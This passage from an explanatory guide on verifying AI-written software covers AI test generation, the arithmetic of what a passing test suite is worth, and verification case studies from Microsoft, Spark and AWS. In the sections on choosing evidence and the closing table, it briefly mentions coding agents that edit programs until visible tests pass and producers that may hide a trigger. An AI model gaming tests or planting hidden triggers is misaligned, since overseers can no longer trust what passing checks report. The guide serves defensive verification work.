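With 16 candidates, a soundness error of 10% and a counterexample rate of 30%, it takes 366 tests to bring this limit below 1%. The experiments used only 16 or 32 tests per problem. With 16 tests and the same error rates, the formula gives a number above 1, which rules nothing out. The case for the method therefore rests on its measured results. These are the figures for the larger of two models, with 7 billion parameters, when it used only its own tests to choose:

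| Problems | Model | One program, correct | Chosen program, correct | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, 16 candidates | Before training | 14.4% | 18.7% | 4 points |
| TACO, 16 candidates | After training | 24.1% | 35.4% | 11 points |
| LiveCodeBench, 32 candidates | Before training | 28.6% | 43.0% | 14 points |
| LiveCodeBench, 32 candidates | After training | 37.0% | 48.8% | 12 points |

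The model wrote better programs after training, so its final scores rose on both benchmarks. The gain from using tests to choose among programs better indicates how useful the tests were, and it grew only on TACO. The model's tests also helped select among stronger models' programs more effectively than those models' own tests did, which is further evidence that its tests improved.

Independently written tests were still useful. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained model scored 46.0% when it chose solutions using the benchmark's public tests alone, and adding its own tests raised this by only about 0.2 points. The trained model scored 54.8% using both the public tests and its own.

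The method needs a correct program for every training problem so that it can check the expected answers. Xu and colleagues had these programs because they used programming-contest problems, but a company commissioning a new database would not have one. The trained model can write tests without a reference program, but then nobody can measure how many of those tests are wrong.

Xu and colleagues used the generated tests to choose between finished programs, so the model never revised a program to pass them. If a coding agent could see the tests and keep editing its program until it passed, the tests would become another visible target. SpecBench's compiler task shows that a richer target can widen the gap.

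## Choosing and combining the evidence to demand

Test suites, fuzzers, proofs and monitors miss different faults, so a verifier usually needs more than one. The right combination depends on how much harm a false pass would do and who wrote the program, so in the procedure below the verifier answers those questions before choosing any checks. The example is a web service that stores private documents.

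1. Write down what the program must do, as claims that a test could refute. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, turn "a user can read only the documents they own" into four such claims. One is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. They also record a question that the specification leaves open, which is whether an administrator may read everything. Do this before seeing the program, so that the producer can't shape the claims to fit it.
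2. Estimate what a false pass would cost, and what it would cost to reject a correct program. A leaked document does much more harm than a badly sorted search page, so it deserves stronger evidence.
3. Decide how far to trust the producer. Count how many of its earlier programs turned out to be faulty, and find out whether it saw the tests or earned a reward for passing them. If it did, use fresh tests and run them where the program can't interfere.
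4. Prove the small part whose failure would do the most harm, if it has a precise specification. Here that might be the function that decides whether a user owns a document.
5. Test the places where the proof stops. The ownership function may be correct although the export page never calls it. The proof may also assume that the rest of the service supplies the right user's identity.
6. Monitor what remains. A monitor could compare the owner of each outgoing document with the user who asked for it and block any mismatch, provided that every document passes through it.
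7. List what no check covered, next to the results. Sion and April's sample report marks repeated payments that reach several servers at once as "not verified", because the test environment did not model them.

### What one pass is worth

Suppose 30 of every 100 programs a verifier receives are faulty and every correct program passes the tests. The value of a pass then depends on how many of the 30 faulty programs the tests catch.

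| Tests | Correct programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Catch 80% of faulty programs | 70 | 6 | 7.9% |
| Catch 5% of faulty programs | 70 | 28.5 | 28.9% |

In general, if *f* is the share of programs that are faulty and *m* is the share of faulty programs that the tests miss,

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)}$$

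The last two rows of the table could describe the same test suite before and after the producer has adapted to it. The report of passed tests would look the same in both cases.

Both *f* and *m* can be much worse than a verifier expects. *BackendForge* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents build web services. Its developers added 640 tests to the original 7,250, mostly about access rights, input checking and sequences of operations. The share of programs that passed every test then fell from 58.9% to 17.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 55.4% to 28.6% for GPT-5.5. If the added tests are right, about seven in ten of the Claude programs that had passed the original tests were faulty, as were about half of the GPT-5.5 programs. The original tests also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

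Whether 7.9% is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose that accepting a faulty program costs €100,000 and rejecting a correct one wastes €5,000 of work. Of the 76 programs that pass the better tests, 70 are correct and 6 (7.9%) are faulty. Accepting them all would cost €600,000 and rejecting them all would cost €350,000, so the verifier should not accept them on this evidence. Accepting them all would be cheaper if fewer than 3.5 faulty programs passed along with the 70 correct ones.

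### When a second check helps

A second check can get the number below 3.5 only if it catches enough of the six faulty programs the tests missed, so the total number it catches matters much less.

| What the second check does | Faulty programs left | Chance that a passing program is faulty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the same faults as the tests | 6 | 7.9% | Reject |
| Catches half of what the tests missed | 3 | 4.1% | Accept |
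| Catches 80%, independently of the tests | 1.2 | 1.7% | Accept |

If the second check is independent and raises no false alarms, accepting the programs that pass it costs €120,000, which is €230,000 less than rejecting everything. The verifier could therefore pay up to about €3,000 per program to run the check on the 76 programs. A check that misses the same faults as the tests is worth nothing, even if it catches 80% of faulty programs when used alone.

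When one AI model writes the program, the tests and the properties, the tests and properties can easily miss the same faults. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the model misreads this as 30 days from the order. The program will refuse some valid refunds and still pass the checks, because the tests and properties contain the same mistake. The tests may still catch a slip in the code, such as a missing case, that the model did not repeat in them.

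Sion and April measured how much a separate tester adds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. The same model, in a fresh context, wrote a second set of tests without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. Sion and April counted how many of 46 planted faults each set caught, and repeated the experiment five times. The builder's tests caught 85% on average and the fresh ones 95%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the fresh tests instead, they caught only 85%. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, but the result shows that switching to another company's model doesn't guarantee better tests.

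Two checks can also be far from independent, as their data show. Claude wrote its fresh tests in two rounds, one from the specification alone and one after also reading the code and the earlier tests. Over 230 trials (46 faults, five runs each), the specification tests missed the fault in 17 trials and the code-based tests missed it in 37. Both rounds missed it in ten trials, compared with about three (17 × 37 / 230) expected if the misses had been independent. The code-based tests caught 87% of the faults that the specification tests had caught, but only 41% of those that the specification tests had missed.

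In the example, this difference would matter. The code-based tests caught 84% of faults overall, so a verifier who assumed independence would expect about one of six faulty programs to remain. At 41%, about 3.5 would remain, which is the break-even point. The 41% is rough because it rests on only 17 misses, and five of the ten joint misses come from a single fault that both rounds missed in every run.

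More checks also mean more false alarms. All the programs in the study were correct, but the two rounds of fresh tests together blocked them in 14 of 15 cases. Many of these failures came from the researchers' test runner, which called some tests without the arguments they needed. The AI builder noticed this when it disputed the failures. With the runner repaired, the tests still blocked 8 of the 15 cases. A verifier who combines checks therefore needs time to investigate failures and should not automatically reject a program that fails a check.

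Sion and April advise against reducing the evidence to a single trust score, because nobody has the data to combine such different results reliably. That is a good reason not to take the percentages above literally for a real program. The calculation is still useful for finding the unknown that matters most, which here is how many of the first check's misses the second check catches.

### Microsoft's checked model and recorded runs

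A proof and a test are less likely to miss the same fault if they examine different things. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a platform for services that must work even if their operators can't be trusted. Several servers keep copies of one transaction log and elect a leader to add entries. A committed entry must never disappear or differ between servers.

Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, did not attempt to prove the 63,000 lines of C++ correct. They wrote a model of the election and copying rules in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to the next, and used it in three ways:

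- *Model checking* examined every state that a limited version of the model could reach.
- *Simulation* followed random sequences of steps through the model for a fixed time.
- *Trace validation* recorded what the real C++ code did during tests, then checked whether the model allowed each recorded run.

Model checking and simulation can find mistakes in the design, but neither examines the code. Trace validation connects the two. Together with careful reading, these methods uncovered six serious bugs:

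| Bug | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| While the group of servers was changing, two leaders could win the same election | Model checking, in a run of 48 hours on a 128-core machine |
| A new leader could commit its predecessor's entries too early | People comparing the code with the model |
| A leader could commit entries after a server had refused them | Trace validation showed that code and model differed, and simulation then found a harmful sequence |
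| A server could delete committed entries | Trace validation |
| A server could confirm entries that might differ from the leader's | Trace validation, during work on the deletion bug |
| A departing server could stop responding too early and leave the system stuck | Simulation, after the team had made the model more realistic |

The existing tests had already triggered the deletion bug, but they passed because their assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation compared every recorded step with the model, so it did not depend on someone having put the right assertion in the right place.

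The team's first repair of the early-commit bug passed all the tests, and they merged it. Months later, after they made the model match the code more closely, simulation showed that the repair violated a safety rule. CCF was already in use then. The election bug did no harm only because operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time.

The table doesn't show which method is best in general, because the team used them at different times on a system they were continually repairing. Trace validation covers only recorded runs. Getting it to work for most of those runs took just two months or so of an engineer's time, much of it spent improving the TLA+ tools.

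### Proofs and tests of the same Spark properties

Apache Spark processes data spread over many machines. Some of its speed comes from replacing one calculation with an equivalent one, and a mistaken equivalence would silently give wrong results. Lee, Wu and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Proof and Property-Based Testing via Property-Templates in Data-Intensive Computing*, had an AI model propose 400 properties. One was that a dataset has at least as many rows as its largest group.

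For each property, GPT-5.5 tried to write a property-based test that ran on Spark itself. It also tried to write a Lean proof for each of the 243 properties that a simplified model of Spark could express. Templates supplied the structure shared by related properties, so GPT-5.5 had to fill in only the parts that differed. The researchers ran each test 20 times and counted a proof or test only if they judged that it addressed the intended property.

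| | Test passed | Test failed | No usable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 130 | 1 | 5 |
| No proof | 251 | 5 | 8 |

The one proved property that failed its test concerned arrays. If we select the negative numbers in an array, then remove everything that appears in the original array, nothing should be left. The proof is valid for the Lean model, where the array always exists, but in Spark the array can be missing, and then the property fails.

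The 130 agreements are good evidence, although 20 passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 14% on the generated data. The proof covers every input in the model of Spark, so the main remaining risk is that the model differs from Spark in a way the generator rarely triggers. The 251 tested but unproved properties are not especially suspicious. GPT-5.5 attempted no proof for 107 of them, because the model of Spark could not express them, and it ran out of attempts on another 138.

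Lee and colleagues had to read the proofs because Lean accepted some that did not establish the intended claim. This happened in 7 of 143 accepted proofs with the templates and 17 of 107 without them. Most of the 7 had a relation that is always true, such as "P or not P", in place of the intended relation between two results.

### Amazon's authorisation engine

AWS decides more than a billion times a second whether a request complies with a customer's access rules. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS replaced the engine that makes these decisions. The new engine had to give the same answers as the old one, which had been in use for about a decade and had no formal specification.

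The team wrote a specification in Dafny and proved 52 facts about it, including that a rule denying access always overrides one that allows it. They then wrote a faster implementation, proved that it matched the specification, and translated it into Java. These proofs could not show that the specification described the old engine, so the team tested that separately:

1. Before proving the implementation, they ran an early version of the specification and the old engine on generated requests, and found 13 differences. Purely random requests would have been nearly useless, because both engines would have denied them immediately. The team wrote generators that made the requests likely to match the rules.
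2. After the proofs, they ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, without letting it affect the answers. This *shadow testing* found seven more differences.

All seven came from errors or omissions in the specification, and none from the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates, but the old engine took them into account.

The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live requests. The zero-failure bound puts the rate of disagreement below about 3 in 10¹⁵, if those requests are representative. At a billion requests a second, that rate would still allow about one disagreement every four days. After the switch, AWS kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month and saw no differences.

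The project took four years, and testing and validation took about a third of the effort. (The four years are calendar time, so the work probably took far more than the four person-years mentioned earlier.)

The proved core of an authorisation system also has to work with the software around it. In the keynote talk *Happiness U-Curve*, Kim (2026) describes tests of the assumptions at the boundaries between a verified core and the surrounding software in a new authorisation system. Kim doesn't name the system, so it may not be the same engine. Its testers wrote about 80 property checks by hand. A generator that produced well-formed inputs found 28% more problems before release than a hand-coded generator, but Kim doesn't give the number of problems, so it is hard to tell how much the first generator added.

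AWS used a combination that took less work for Cedar, its language for access rules. Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024) proved properties of a model, wrote the production code by hand, and compared the two on random inputs, which AWS says numbered in the millions. They used property-based tests for the parts the model left out. Chakarov and colleagues consider their own method stronger because they derived the production code from a proved implementation, whereas only testing connects Cedar's code to its model.

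Cedar's generator is part of the evidence. Ng and colleagues proved that their generator produces schemas with more than one kind of request at least 27% of the time, provided its settings allow them. A verifier can be confident that thousands of tests will include many such schemas.

### The least evidence to accept

No study has established how much evidence is enough in each of these situations, so the last column separates what research or arithmetic supports from what is only the author's judgement.

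| Situation | Least evidence that would justify acceptance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Careful producer; mistakes are cheap and easy to notice | A few tests with expected answers from the specification | Author's judgement |
| Careful producer; mistakes are costly but reversible | Tests and properties from the specification, and a sample of mutants to check that they detect faults | Author's judgement |
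| Coding agent that could see the tests | Fresh tests, written from the specification in a separate context and run where the agent can't reach them | SpecBench and ImpossibleBench show that passing visible tests is not enough; the number of fresh tests is the author's judgement |
| Program that reads files from strangers | Fuzzing with sanitizers, repeated after each change | OSS-Fuzz data show that early sessions often find bugs; when to stop is the author's judgement |
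| Replacement for a working program | Comparison with the old program on real requests, before the new one takes over | Amazon's seven late differences; the zero-failure bound gives the number of requests |
| Program that can take irreversible actions | A fail-closed monitor that every such action must pass through, and tests that useful work still gets done | Proofs cover the rules as written; whether the rules are enough is the author's judgement |
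| Program in which even a very rare fault would be disastrous | A proof of the critical part, tests that compare it with the real system, and a list of its assumptions | Arithmetic rules out testing alone; the rest is the author's judgement |
| Producer who may have hidden a trigger | A proof of the verifier's own specification, or a sound check of every output; otherwise reject | Goldwasser and colleagues show that testing alone can fail; rejecting is the author's judgement |
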